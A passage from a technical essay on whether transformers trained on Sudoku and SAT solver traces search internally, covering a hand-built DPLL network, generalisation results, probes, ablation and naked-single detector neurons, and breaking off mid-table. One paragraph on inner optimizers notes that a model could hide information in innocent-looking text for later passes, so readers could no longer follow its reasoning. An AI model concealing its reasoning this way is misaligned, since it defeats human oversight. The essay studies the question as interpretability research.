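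An attention head can check all the clauses at once, so the depth of the computation is the same for ten clauses as for eighty. To detect a contradiction, the head gives each clause the score −E(C)·N(A) and gives a fixed token at the start of the text the score −0.5. If E(C)·N(A) is 0 for any clause, that clause scores higher than the fixed token and the head outputs 1. Otherwise the fixed token scores highest and the head outputs 0. Another head gives the fixed token a score of −1.5. If no clause has a product of 0, this head selects every clause with a product of 1 and averages their vectors, which yields all the literals that one round of unit propagation can deduce.

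The last two layers combine these results, and the output layer applies the rules of DPLL in a fixed order of priority: a final verdict, backtracking, a forced literal, and, if none of these applies, a guess. Backtracking can take many passes because, after the marker, the network copies the previous attempt up to its last guess, one token per pass, and then writes the negation of that guess.

Pan and colleagues also built this network, using a tool that converts array code into transformer weights. The tool accepts only a straight sequence of statements, without loops or branches that depend on the data, so repetition has to come from running the network again on its own output. The network gave the correct verdict on all 51 test sets, each made up of 2,000 formulas. The formulas had 4 to 20 variables.

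The network comes closest to comparing alternatives when it chooses a guess. In the constructed version, an attention head helps the network pick the literal that appears most often in the remaining clauses. This compares options in the activations, but by how often each literal appears, not by what would follow from guessing it. If scoring options were enough for search, every language model would be searching at every token, because it scores every possible next token. A useful definition of internal search has to require that the network compute something about where the alternatives lead.

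The network and the text it writes search together, but no single pass through the network has to search. A trained network could therefore write flawless DPLL traces even if premise 4 were false. The written search is also fairly general, since the formula is part of the input and programmers can translate many planning and scheduling problems into SAT.

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Gradient descent may instead produce a network that looks several steps ahead or relies on shortcuts that fail on unusual formulas. The theorem also does not limit what a transformer can do in one pass. It removes one reason for inferring internal search from correct traces, but whether trained networks search internally has to be tested by experiment.

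### Direct and amortized optimization

A related distinction concerns when the work of optimization takes place. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, calls it direct optimization when a system computes a solution to a new problem on the spot, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. In amortized optimization, a system learns a function from a dataset of problems and solutions, and applies that function to new problems. Learning the function is expensive but each use is cheap, so the cost is spread over many uses. For a SAT formula F, the two look like this:

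direct: A* = argmax over A of (the number of clauses of F that A satisfies)

amortized: φ* = argmin over φ of (the average of L(A*, f_φ(F)) over training pairs (F, A*))

Here f_φ is a network with weights φ, and L measures how far its output is from the known solution. A direct optimizer must repeat the maximisation for every formula, whereas an amortized one only has to compute f_φ(F).

Trace imitation is amortized optimization, but what it amortizes depends on the training data. A network trained on final answers has to learn the whole mapping from puzzle to solution, while one trained on full traces learns only to predict the next step from the text so far. Repeating that prediction can add up to direct optimization in the text. Millidge similarly describes chain-of-thought prompting as a way to get a basic form of direct optimization from a language model.

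With enough computation, a tree search can find moves unlike any it has made before, whereas an amortized system depends on its training data and how well it generalises. Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer for this reason. One commenter objected that modelling a distribution is not inherently benign, since one can describe any behaviour as a distribution.

In these terms, the argument for inner optimizers is that amortized training will produce a direct optimizer inside the learned function. Millidge thinks this is possible, but that powerful direct optimizers are hard to build in a fixed-length pass with no recurrence or support for branching. Another commenter found this too confident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and the space of networks without recurrence is very large. The network that checks every assignment in parallel supports the commenter's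 view on small problems, but it would have to be very wide to solve large ones, which supports Millidge's view.

Millidge also separates optimizers that work within one pass from those that form across several passes by storing information in the output tokens. Solver traces are an example of the second kind in which anyone can read the guesses. A model might instead encode hidden information in innocent-looking text for its later passes to use, and readers could then no longer follow the search from the text. This is harder to do in solver traces than in ordinary prose because each token has a fixed meaning, but a network could still encode something in the order of its deductions.

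### Doubts about the concept of search

Whether a process counts as search can depend on where we draw its boundary. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection, which can generate and evaluate many options before settling on one, from control, which follows a single path and can't take back a step, as with a guided missile. A chess program is a controller in the actual game but uses selection when it searches its tree of possible moves. A good search algorithm also contains a kind of controller, because evaluating each option takes time it can't recover, so it has to choose well what to try next. A network that writes SAT traces can be this controller, picking each guess without comparing outcomes, while the selection takes place in the text.

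In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) say they are still confused about what search inside a network would look like. One difficulty is that people rarely search by listing complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats that every successful plan has to deal with, and a traveller can know that a trip will require a flight before choosing the exact destination. If a network worked with constraints in this way, researchers who looked only for candidate solutions in its activations would miss the search.

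They also give a reason to doubt that transformers favour search. Each layer has its own weights, so a network that uses the same evaluation routine at five points in a pass has to learn it five times. This weakens Hubinger and colleagues' argument that search is favoured because it compresses complicated behaviour into a short description. A search that repeats its routines across layers may not have a short description in a transformer's weights.

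Recurrent networks avoid this problem because they run the same layers repeatedly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares. The network stores future moves as activations and builds its plans starting from the boxes and the target squares. This is much closer to internal search than anything in the SAT construction, but it is evidence about recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, not transformers trained to imitate traces.

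A wider definition of search would not settle the matter. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half at a time, while gradient descent keeps one option and modifies it. A definition that covers both, along with evolution and tree search, excludes very little. It might even include an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label. But a narrow definition may miss what a network has learned, because one pass through the network can only approximate a search that might run for any length of time, probably with heuristics.

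Parts of a search, such as evaluating or eliminating an option, may therefore be easier to look for than a complete search procedure. Even a complete procedure need not have one consistent objective, so finding the procedure would not necessarily reveal a goal.

Probe results are also hard to interpret. NicholasKees and janus give the example of linear probes that seem to find the concept of king safety in AlphaZero but might instead detect something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. A negative result is ambiguous too, because the network may represent its candidates in a format that the probe cannot read.

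### Four tests

Researchers can still test for properties that a general procedure should have, even if they disagree about calling it search. One such property is the reuse of a rule across positions. The rule for a naked single is the same in all 81 cells of a Sudoku grid, so a network could learn it once or learn many local versions. Experimenters can check whether the network applies the rule with the same internal components at different positions. The construction by Pan and colleagues passes this test because the same attention head handles every clause, while a lookup table fails. Repeated unit propagation also passes, so reuse is evidence of a general rule but not of search.

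A good procedure should also depend only on the current state, so it should consider the same next steps when two different histories lead to the same partial solution with the same possibilities left. A network that instead follows patterns in the recorded path might choose differently after a long series of failed guesses than after none. A test for this must allow for backtracking, since a solver must know which of its current values were guesses to reverse the right one. A network may also have to copy from an earlier attempt, as the SAT construction does after each backtracking marker.

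Solving new instances is evidence that a network has learned a procedure rather than memorised answers, and solving harder or larger ones can also rule out shortcuts that work only on puzzles like those in training. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network can have a sound procedure and still fail on larger instances. The SAT construction carries out a complete search for up to p variables, but its vectors have no coordinates for variable p + 1, so it needs new weights to handle a larger formula. A trained network could likewise fail on long inputs, for instance because it cannot keep track of positions it never encountered in training.

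Accepting new goals is the most demanding test and the closest to general-purpose search. NicholasKees and janus point out that a retargetable search has to receive its target as an input, because a target built into the procedure cannot change. The SAT construction partly meets this condition. It accepts any formula of the right size, but its output rules always direct it toward an assignment that satisfies the formula. It could not look for the satisfying assignment with the fewest true variables unless someone expressed that goal in extra clauses or changed the weights. A Sudoku network whose weights encode the rules of the game is even less flexible. If a puzzle also required each diagonal to contain every digit once, the network would need a way to take in the new rule and use it in its deductions.

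## How well the trained solvers generalise

Premise 3 concerns whether a trained solver uses a search procedure or shortcuts. How much the solver's score helps to settle this depends on how much the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles. Shah and colleagues mostly tested on the same kind of puzzles as in training. Giannoulis and colleagues included puzzles that require guessing, and Pan and colleagues varied both the statistics and the size of their formulas.

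### Sudoku without guesses

Shah and colleagues trained a transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million of the puzzles that their seven strategies can solve, and tested it on 100,000 others. The experiment varied the order in which the training text listed the missing cells:

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
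| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| The solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |

In the last row, all of the network's wrong digits are in the 12.82% of puzzles it did not solve, so it must have got about 45% of the cells wrong in those puzzles (5.77 divided by 12.82), assuming they had as many empty cells as the others. One wrong digit spoils later deductions, and the network cannot take a digit back in this format.

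Shah and colleagues then separated the choice of cell from the choice of digit. At each step, the solver provided the easiest cell and the network only had to choose its digit. Cell accuracy rose to 99.02%, so these hints removed about five-sixths of the errors.

Choosing the cell is harder because it includes much of the work of filling it. To fill a given cell, the network has to consider the 20 other cells in its row, column and box, and sometimes a chain of eliminations elsewhere. When it chooses the cell itself, it has to find one among 50 or more empty cells where this reasoning leaves a single digit. It also writes the row number first, so it has to settle on at least the right row in a single forward pass. The solver names a cell only when its digit follows from the strategies, so the hint also indicates that the digit can be deduced, and 99.02% probably overstates how well the network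 would fill cells without that information.

Hints at test time raised the cell accuracy of the network trained in random order by only about three points, to 54.57%. In random order, the network often has to predict digits that depend on many unwritten steps. Shah and colleagues suggest that trying to learn these hard cases may have kept the network from learning the easy ones.

Other work supports the importance of order. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the same puzzles to train a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in any set of hidden cells and so can complete a grid in any order. The model solved 6.88% of the puzzles when it filled cells in random order. With the same weights, it solved 89.49% when it always filled the cell where the most likely digit had the largest lead over the runner-up. A short piece of code outside the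 network applies this rule by comparing all the empty cells, a comparison that Shah and colleagues' network had to learn. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a small add-on network learned only the order in which a billion-parameter diffusion model should fill the cells. The learned order clearly outperformed several fixed rules, including one based on Shah and colleagues' solver.

Shah and colleagues raised the score to 94.21% with beam search, in which a program keeps the five most probable partial solutions at each step instead of one. This fixed more than half of the failures. The search runs outside the network, which supplies the probabilities. The method works only if those probabilities are usually lower along a path that contains a mistake.

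These results are compatible with the network having learned a general deductive procedure. The test puzzles were new, and the network had to work out strategies for eliminating candidates, or equivalents, from the digits alone. The solver's order also helped on Zebra puzzles, where the player uses verbal clues to match people to houses and drinks. A separate network solved 91.17% of these after training in solver order, compared with 79.36% after training in a fixed order.

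The errors fit a collection of narrow rules better than a single general one. Accuracy was almost perfect on the easiest Sudokus but only about 50% on those with difficulty ratings of 3 to 3.5, even though the same seven strategies solve them all. The network also missed easy cells more often when the deduction depended on a box than when it depended on a row or column. A program that applied the same rule to rows, columns and boxes would not have this weakness. Shah and colleagues suspect that the cause is the input format, which states each cell's row and column but not its box. That would explain why the rule for boxes is harder to learn, but the difference still suggests that the network learned that rule separately.

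### Puzzles beyond the seven strategies

Giannoulis and colleagues give the accuracy of Shah and colleagues' network as 67.16% on the whole public collection of 3 million puzzles, of which the seven strategies solve 1.9 million. From this one can estimate how it does on the 1.1 million puzzles that its teacher could not solve:

(0.6716 × 3.0 − 0.8718 × 1.9) / 1.1 ≈ 0.326

The estimate of about a third assumes that the test samples are representative and that the figure of 1.9 million is accurate enough. Kim and colleagues measured 32.57% directly on these harder puzzles, which agrees with the estimate but does not independently confirm it. Weighting 87.18% and 32.57% by the numbers of puzzles gives exactly 67.16%. The same calculation reproduces the total that Giannoulis and colleagues list for the diffusion model, whose code they say was not available. They probably calculated both totals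 from the published scores, so the evidence for the one-third figure is Kim and colleagues' measurement.

A third is more than one would expect from a network that could only repeat its teacher's strategies. The network may have learned further deduction rules, or it may reject some digits by following their consequences internally, which would be a small internal search. It may also have guessed correctly, since it still has to write a digit when it runs out of deductions. If a cell has two candidates, a guess will be right about half the time, and one correct digit is often enough to make the rest of the puzzle easy. Comparing the network's accuracy with chance on the first digit that the seven strategies cannot reach would help to separate these explanations.

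Giannoulis and colleagues used the same architecture but trained it on traces with guesses and dead ends, from a solver whose only deductions were naked and hidden singles. The network writes the whole search itself, and its answer for each cell is the last digit it wrote there. They also used their own random puzzles to retrain two older recurrent networks, which produce the whole grid without written steps.

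| Network | Written steps | Within the seven strategies | Beyond them | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Deductions | 87.18% | 32.57% | 67.16% |
| Kim and colleagues | Digits, clearest cell first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 74.97% |
| Recurrent Relational Network, retrained | None | 98.3% | about 82% | 92.4% |
| Recurrent Transformer, retrained | None | 99.3% | about 81% | 92.5% |
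| Giannoulis and colleagues | Deductions, guesses, dead ends | 99.5% | about 98% | 98.9% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns by the same calculation as above.

Writing out trial and error seems to make a large difference, since accuracy on puzzles that the seven strategies cannot solve rises from a third to about 98%. Even on puzzles they can solve, a network that uses two simple rules and guessing does better than one trained on the seven strategies. This fits premise 2, because the result of a search is much easier to predict when the trace includes the search.

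The two studies differ in more than trace format, though. Shah and colleagues trained on 1.8 million puzzles, while Giannoulis and colleagues trained on about 96 million (3 million steps with 32 new puzzles each). They also included puzzles that require guesses, and changed the loss and the text encoding of moves. Training data alone can make a large difference. Retraining the Recurrent Relational Network on the random puzzles raised its score on the whole collection from 79.6% to 92.4%.

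The recurrent networks solve about four-fifths of the puzzles that the seven strategies cannot solve, and they do so entirely in their activations, so most of these harder puzzles do not require written guesses. The scores do not show whether the networks use stronger deductions or something like internal trial and error. The result does not carry over directly to an ordinary transformer, because both networks run the same layers repeatedly and their designs use knowledge of Sudoku's constraints.

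### Why one guess is usually enough

Giannoulis and colleagues found that puzzles that need guesses almost never require many guesses inside one another, so solving them is weaker evidence of search than it would be if they did. They call a guess a backdoor if, once it is made, naked and hidden singles complete the grid. They allowed a network one guess at a time. If the simple rules then failed to finish the puzzle without a second guess, the network started again from the position before the guess, with no memory of the attempt. This method solved 99.8% of random puzzles, so at least that many have a backdoor or need no guess.

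A correct digit is not always a backdoor, so the choice of guess matters. Giannoulis and colleagues calculated that a player who knew the solution but filled in a random empty cell would need a median of 2.3 attempts. Their network, trained for this experiment only on successful guesses, needed a median of 1.5.

A search that goes only one guess deep stays small. If 50 cells are empty and each has three candidates, there are 150 possible first guesses, and a program can test each one with simple rules. A second level of guessing gives up to 150 × 147 = 22,050 ordered pairs, and each further level multiplies the number again.

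High accuracy on random Sudokus is therefore weak evidence of deep search. Only about 200 of 100,000 random puzzles could need a second guess inside the first. A network with 98.9% accuracy fails about 1,100 of them, so it could fail every puzzle that needs deeper search and still get this score. Its traces probably do contain some nested guesses, because it will sometimes choose a correct digit that is not a backdoor. Accuracy by depth of guessing would be more informative than overall accuracy.

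Giannoulis and colleagues also applied their method to 1-in-3 SAT, which is NP-complete like ordinary SAT but requires exactly one literal in each clause to be true. The network solved 99.1% of the test formulas. But the formulas had 25 variables and only 15 clauses, and the program that generated them built each one around a known solution. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 3/8, so a random formula of this size has on average 2²⁵ × (3/8)¹⁵ ≈ 14 solutions, and formulas built around a solution tend to have more. With so many solutions, most guesses don't lead to a dead end. The example trace in their paper contains six guesses and no dead end, and one guess is for a variable that appears in no clause. The result shows that the trace format works for a second problem, but it hardly tests backtracking.

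### SAT formulas with different statistics

Pan and colleagues designed a stricter test. They trained transformers with 70 and 160 million parameters on DPLL traces, using formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. Random 3-SAT formulas are usually satisfiable if they have far fewer than 4.26 clauses per variable and usually unsatisfiable if they have far more, so a network could often guess the answer by counting clauses and variables. Pan and colleagues kept the ratio between 4.1 and 4.4 to prevent this. One of their datasets also pairs each satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one that differs by a single literal, which leaves almost no statistical difference to exploit.

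Pan and colleagues trained each network on one of three kinds of formula and tested it on all three: the paired formulas, ordinary random ones, and skewed ones in which some variables and signs are more common than others. For sizes within the training range, 99.11% to 100% of the verdicts were correct in every combination of training and test formulas. They also checked whether every token was a legal DPLL move, allowing any choice of guesses and any order of deductions, and found that 86% to 99% of the traces were fully valid.

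This is better evidence than the Sudoku scores that the networks learned a procedure. They did not depend on the statistics of their training formulas, and they mostly followed the rules of DPLL even where the rules allowed more than one next step. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which transformers had to answer logic problems in a single pass and failed on problems from a different distribution, even when the number of propositions was the same. The learned rules seem to transfer because the networks write out their steps, so the result supports written search more than internal search.

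The networks gave correct verdicts more often than they wrote valid traces. In the worst case, networks trained on skewed formulas with 11 to 15 variables gave the right verdict for 99.81% of the paired formulas but wrote valid traces for only 86.06%, so at least one trace in eight broke a rule and still ended correctly. The networks may have taken shortcuts, using evidence that they did not write down. A more ordinary explanation is that many illegal steps are harmless. For instance, a network that abandons a branch too early will still be right to report "unsatisfiable" if the formula has no solution. Such a network approximates DPLL well but lacks DPLL's guarantee of a correct answer.

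### Larger formulas

Pan and colleagues tested every network on formulas with 4 to 20 variables, and accuracy fell sharply when there were more variables than in training. They conclude that the networks did not learn an algorithm that works for inputs of any length. They see this as consistent with their theorem, in which the size of the transformer depends on the number of variables.

The theorem alone does not explain the failure. Pan and colleagues' hand-built network handles every size from 4 to 20 variables with a single set of weights, so suitable weights exist for the whole range. Unfamiliar variable names do not explain the failure either, because they renumbered the variables in the training formulas. Networks that never saw more than 10 variables at once had still seen all 20 names.

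Part of the fall in accuracy could come from the scoring. The networks can handle at most 850 tokens, and the scoring counts a formula as wrong if a network reaches no verdict within that limit, so accuracy can drop below the 50% expected from guessing. A 20-variable formula takes at most 352 tokens, and the hand-built network never needed more than about 485 for its trace, so the two would just fit together. The limit therefore mainly affects networks whose traces are longer than necessary.

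Encoding position is a more serious difficulty. These networks encode where tokens are in the text with rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens as a rotation. For a network trained on 6 to 10 variables, the longest formula has 176 tokens. If the training traces are no longer than those of the hand-built network, the longest complete training text has about 315 tokens. A formula with 20 variables takes at least 328, so the network would have to handle distances that were absent from its training before it wrote its first guess. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which tests small transformers on larger inputs than they trained on, notes that success is known to depend strongly on the architecture, especially on how it encodes positions.

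Attention can also lose precision as the text grows. In the hand-built network's check for contradictions, the fixed token scores −0.5 and every clause that can still be true scores −1 or less. Attention weights are proportional to e^(β × score), where β controls how strongly the head favours the highest score. If there is no contradiction, nearly all the weight should go to the fixed token. Suppose that k clauses have a score of −1 and the rest have much lower scores. The share that wrongly goes to clauses is then

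k·e^(−β/2) / (1 + k·e^(−β/2))

With β = 10, this is about 12% for 20 such clauses and 35% for 80. With β = 20, it is below 1% in both cases. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied β in the hand-built network. The network made no mistakes on the paired formulas at β = 17.5 and above, but at lower values it made more mistakes on formulas with more variables. A network can therefore contain the right algorithm and still fail on larger inputs because its attention is too diffuse.

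Diffuse attention should cause a gradual decline, though, because β has to rise by only about 1.4 to keep the error the same when k doubles. A sharp fall suggests that something else is involved, such as unfamiliar positions or accumulating errors. Phua and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in a simpler task, where a network had to confirm that it had visited all k branches of a tree. If the network retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, it retrieves all k correctly with probability of about rᵏ, which closely matched the results. With r = 0.99, that is 96% for 4 facts but only 28% for 128. When the researchers changed the trace so that each step listed the branches already visited, the network could learn the task reliably.

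Experiments on other tasks suggest that networks can sometimes learn a rule that works on problems much longer than those they were trained on. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), transformers learned to follow chains of symbolic operations by writing out each step. On one version of the task, transformers trained on chains of length 5 had near-perfect accuracy at length 160. On another version, attention to the relevant clause weakened further along the text, and the networks generalised less well.

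The best evidence that context is a major obstacle comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute programs in a small programming language, one step at a time. After each part of the computation finished, an outside rule erased its steps from the context and kept only the result. The training programs were random and meaningless, with traces of at most 128 lines. The network then executed programs written by people, including one that solves SAT, and got every token right. The longest traces, from arithmetic, had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit. The network used rotary encodings, as Pan and colleagues' did, so these encodings do not prevent a small transformer from doing very long computations if each step needs only a short context.

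Xu and colleagues' network received the solving program as part of its input, so it did not have to discover how to solve SAT. It learned a fixed set of small operations, and the training data deliberately covered them all. A network trained on solver traces has to infer the algorithm from examples of its use, and no comparable result exists for such a network. Phua and colleagues found that their networks solved almost no 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables when they had to do unit propagation themselves, although those networks had only about 6 million parameters and 5,000 training traces.

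The drop in accuracy at new sizes is weak evidence that Pan and colleagues' networks lack the rules of DPLL, since even a correct implementation can fail this way. It does count against their having learned a procedure that works at any size, because such a procedure includes both the rules and a way to find the relevant clauses. One test would be to lengthen a formula without changing its logic, for example by repeating the clauses of a 10-variable formula until it is as long as a 20-variable one. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the length of the text, and if it stayed high, the cause would be the number of variables.

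## What the networks compute inside

A network's scores rarely show whether it uses one general rule or many local ones. Several research groups have therefore examined activations, mostly with linear probes and ablation, in small networks that solve Sudoku or SAT.

### What probes and ablation can establish

For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. To test whether this vector x contains a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe computes

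P(yes) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit w and b on examples. The weights w define a direction in the activations. If the probe is accurate on new puzzles, a later layer could read the fact from that direction.

Later layers don't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from a network's activations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) gives an example from Sudoku. It studies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that learns from puzzles and their solutions, without solver traces. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. But removing the probes' directions from the activations affected the answers about as little as removing random directions. The answers therefore didn't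 depend on the directions the probes found, though the network may still use the information, since other directions can carry it too.

Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a component, by removing it or averaging it out and measuring the effect. A related method, patching, replaces an activation with one from another input. A large effect shows that the output depends on the component, provided that a similar change elsewhere has a much smaller effect. A small effect is harder to interpret because, as Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, if two components do the same job, either can compensate for the loss of the other.

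Such tests also can't distinguish between some explanations. In one example from Palumbo and colleagues, a network computes 1/x from a positive number x, while the proposed explanation uses x itself at that step. Swapping in values from other inputs has the same effect under both accounts, because x and 1/x determine each other.

### Candidate sets in the network's output

Shah and colleagues tested whether their Sudoku network keeps track of the candidates in each empty cell, as their solver does. They gave it a partly filled grid followed by the row and column of an empty cell, and read its scores for the next token. If the solver had k candidates for that cell, they took the network's k highest-scoring digits as its candidate set. On average, the network's set contained 93.19% of the solver's candidates when 35 cells were filled and 99.37% when 75 were. The test covered every empty cell,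 including those the network would not have chosen next, but only in puzzles it solved correctly.

The paper's abstract calls this linear probing, but the method reads the network's output directly and trains no probe. This is an advantage because the result can't come from a probe that learned the rules of Sudoku itself. The overlap is also well above that of a network that ranked the correct digit first and the others at random, which would average 56% on cells with two candidates and 50% on cells with three.

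The test is also easier than it looks. The solver supplies k, the number of candidates for a cell, so the network does not have to determine it. Late in a puzzle, many cells have a single candidate, and for those the overlap only measures whether the network's top digit is correct.

A larger problem is that the network receives the cell's position before the researchers read its scores, so it could work out the candidates for that one cell without keeping track of any others. To choose the next cell, however, it has to compare cells before it has written a position, and it makes most of its mistakes at this step. The result shows that candidate information is available when the network picks a digit, but not that the network uses candidate sets to choose the next cell. Testing that would require changing the candidate information inside the network and checking whether its choice of cell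 changed too.

### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow ran tests of this kind on their eight-layer transformer, which has a 576-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on traces for 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 new grids. Each token in their format stands for a digit in a particular cell, so each prediction is a choice among 729 placements. They placed most of their probes at the marker that ends the clues, before the network has filled in any cells.

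| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | Accuracy peaks at about 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | Perfect in layers 4 to 6, worse in the last layer |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | Perfect from the middle layers on |

The network seems to organise the board by the units that Sudoku's rules apply to. These 243 facts are enough to recover the candidates. Let R, C and B be 1 if a digit is present in a cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is a candidate in an empty cell exactly when

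R + C + B = 0

A linear probe can check this with a threshold on the sum. It can't recover the contents of a cell the same way, because when R, C and B are all 1, the digit may be in the cell, or the cell may be empty and the digit may appear elsewhere in all three units.

The directions of the candidate probes support this account. If each direction were the sum of three equally long, perpendicular directions for the row, column and box, the cosine between two cells' directions for the same digit would be 1/3 when the cells share one unit and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and values near zero for cells that share no unit. The network's size may have contributed to this arrangement, since 576 dimensions have room for 243 independent directions but not for 729. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only one size, so it is unclear whether a wider network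 would arrange its directions the same way.

The representation also follows the board as the network fills it in. Probes fitted at the end of the clues made more and more errors later in the trace, mainly because their thresholds were set on sparse grids, whereas near the end almost every digit is present in almost every unit. In the middle layers, the probes still scored digits present in a unit higher than absent ones.

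### Does the network use this information?

To test for use, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the next placement in each, digit d in cell (r, c). They changed the activations as if d were already in that cell's row, column and box:

x′ = x + Σ (w·x_after − w·x) w

Here x comes from the board before the placement and x_after from the board after it. The sum runs over the three probe directions, each scaled to length 1. All other activations at that point stayed the same.

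The original placement's logit, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities, averaged 16.8. The intervention lowered it by about 25 at the layer with the strongest effect, and the top prediction changed in about 99% of cases. Around three-quarters of the new predictions at the most affected layers were valid placements on the original board, so the intervention did not simply scramble the output.

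The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a board often has several forced moves and a modest intervention can be enough to make another one the top prediction. The top prediction also changed in at least 95% of cases when the researchers intervened in early layers, where probes don't yet find the stable representation. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching method, and they did not compare it with random directions, unlike Rodrigues and Kang, who did so for HRM. The size of the fall and the valid replacements are better evidence than the change in top prediction.

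Many attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on one row, column or box, or on a group of three. Such a head lowers the logits of digits already present in its unit and raises those of missing digits. When the researchers replaced the output of three heads with its average over many puzzles, the logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the units those heads covered, which multiplies the odds of those placements by 2.6 to 5.4. The logits of illegal placements fell slightly in units of the same type elsewhere on the board.

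This control strengthens the result by showing that each head enforces the rule in a particular place. The effects are small compared with a fall of 25 logits, probably because several heads cover the same units. The analysis does not explain how a head selects the positions it attends to.

Unlike Shah and colleagues' network, this one seems to have no special difficulty with boxes. Each of its tokens represents a whole placement, without making the row, column or box explicit. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' suspicion that their input format made boxes harder for their network.

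### Detectors for naked singles

The last step, choosing which cell to fill, takes place in the final layer's MLP, a block of 3,456 neurons that processes the vector after attention. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the network has usually picked the right digit before this step. In more than a million naked singles, the correct digit already had the highest logit among the nine options for its cell 98.77% of the time.

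Out of about 280,000 combinations of neuron and cell, 91 showed a clear gap between the neuron's average activation when the cell had one candidate and its averages for every other number of candidates. Each of these 91 neurons responds to a naked single in one particular cell. Together they cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on other cells. The correct digit already has the highest logit in the cell, so it remains the highest, and all nine logits rise relative to those in the rest of the board.

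The ablation test used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. The researchers averaged out the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill:

| Placement | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The naked single whose neurons they ablated | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| The other naked single | +0.66 | not given |

A fall of 11.4 logits divides the odds of a placement by about 90,000, so the network almost never makes that placement without its detector, even though the middle layers still favour the right digit. Since the other naked single is on the same board in the same forward pass, general damage to the network can't explain the result.

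The paper reports a smaller direct boost of 3.0 logits per neuron. That figure comes from the neuron's output weights, so it is probably the boost per unit of activation. The detectors typically fire at about three units or more above their usual level, which would bring the total boost close to the measured fall.

Kniazev and Fijalkow show which neurons detect naked singles, but not how the network turns the constraint information into something those neurons can use. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of the 243 facts can detect a naked single. Suppose a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8. The three counts add up to eight, and only 9 is left. If the row, column and box instead all contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, the counts add up to twelve, but five candidates remain. Some step before the detectors must therefore prevent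 the same digit from being counted twice.

### One rule or 81?

These findings are relevant to premise 3, that training finds a general procedure rather than many shortcuts. The constraint information is evidence for a general procedure. A 7 in row 4 affects every empty cell in that row, so the network does not need a separate copy of that information for each cell. The same heads also serve many cells and all nine digits, a regularity that would be unlikely in a collection of memorised patterns.

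The detectors support the other view, because the network has learned the last step of the naked-single rule separately for each cell. Training could in principle get one detector wrong and leave the others intact. A larger grid would need new detectors, since learning the detector for one cell would not provide the detector for another.

The architecture may make a separate detector for each cell necessary, though. The network has to compare all 81 cells in one forward pass, at one position in the text, and an MLP can't run the same neuron once for each cell. Each detector is also far broader than a memorised pattern, because it works for any digit and any arrangement of the surrounding clues. The network is best described as applying a general rule for the standard grid through many local parts. The duplication still weakens the argument that training favours general procedures because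 they are short to describe, since 81 copies of a rule take up more weights than one.

The circuit computes everything from digits already on the board. It does not search by testing a value and computing the consequences. It also has no counterpart to the future moves that researchers found in the activations of the recurrent Sokoban network.

### A network that checks every assignment

A much smaller transformer does appear to compare alternatives internally. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer network to decide whether 2-SAT formulas, which have two literals per clause, are satisfiable. Every formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network's residual stream has 128 dimensions, and its MLPs have 512 neurons each. The researchers labeled the formulas with a conventional solver but gave the network no solver traces, and it had to answer in one forward pass. It classified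 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

The first layer brings together the two literals of each clause. In the second layer, only 34 neurons have much influence on the output, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so these neurons can cover them all. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the output "satisfiable", so the output works roughly like a logical "or".

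A single neuron can test an assignment because attention can add up information from all the clauses. If the assignment makes both literals false in n clauses, a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − n) is active only when n is 0, which means the assignment satisfies the formula. The trained neurons match this pattern less closely, since some respond to several assignments and some become less active when a certain assignment satisfies the formula.

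Palumbo and colleagues measured how well two descriptions of these neurons fit. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron, while the other uses decision trees, which can include exceptions.

| Description | Wrong about the internal pattern | Wrong about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | about 31% of formulas | about 0.3% |
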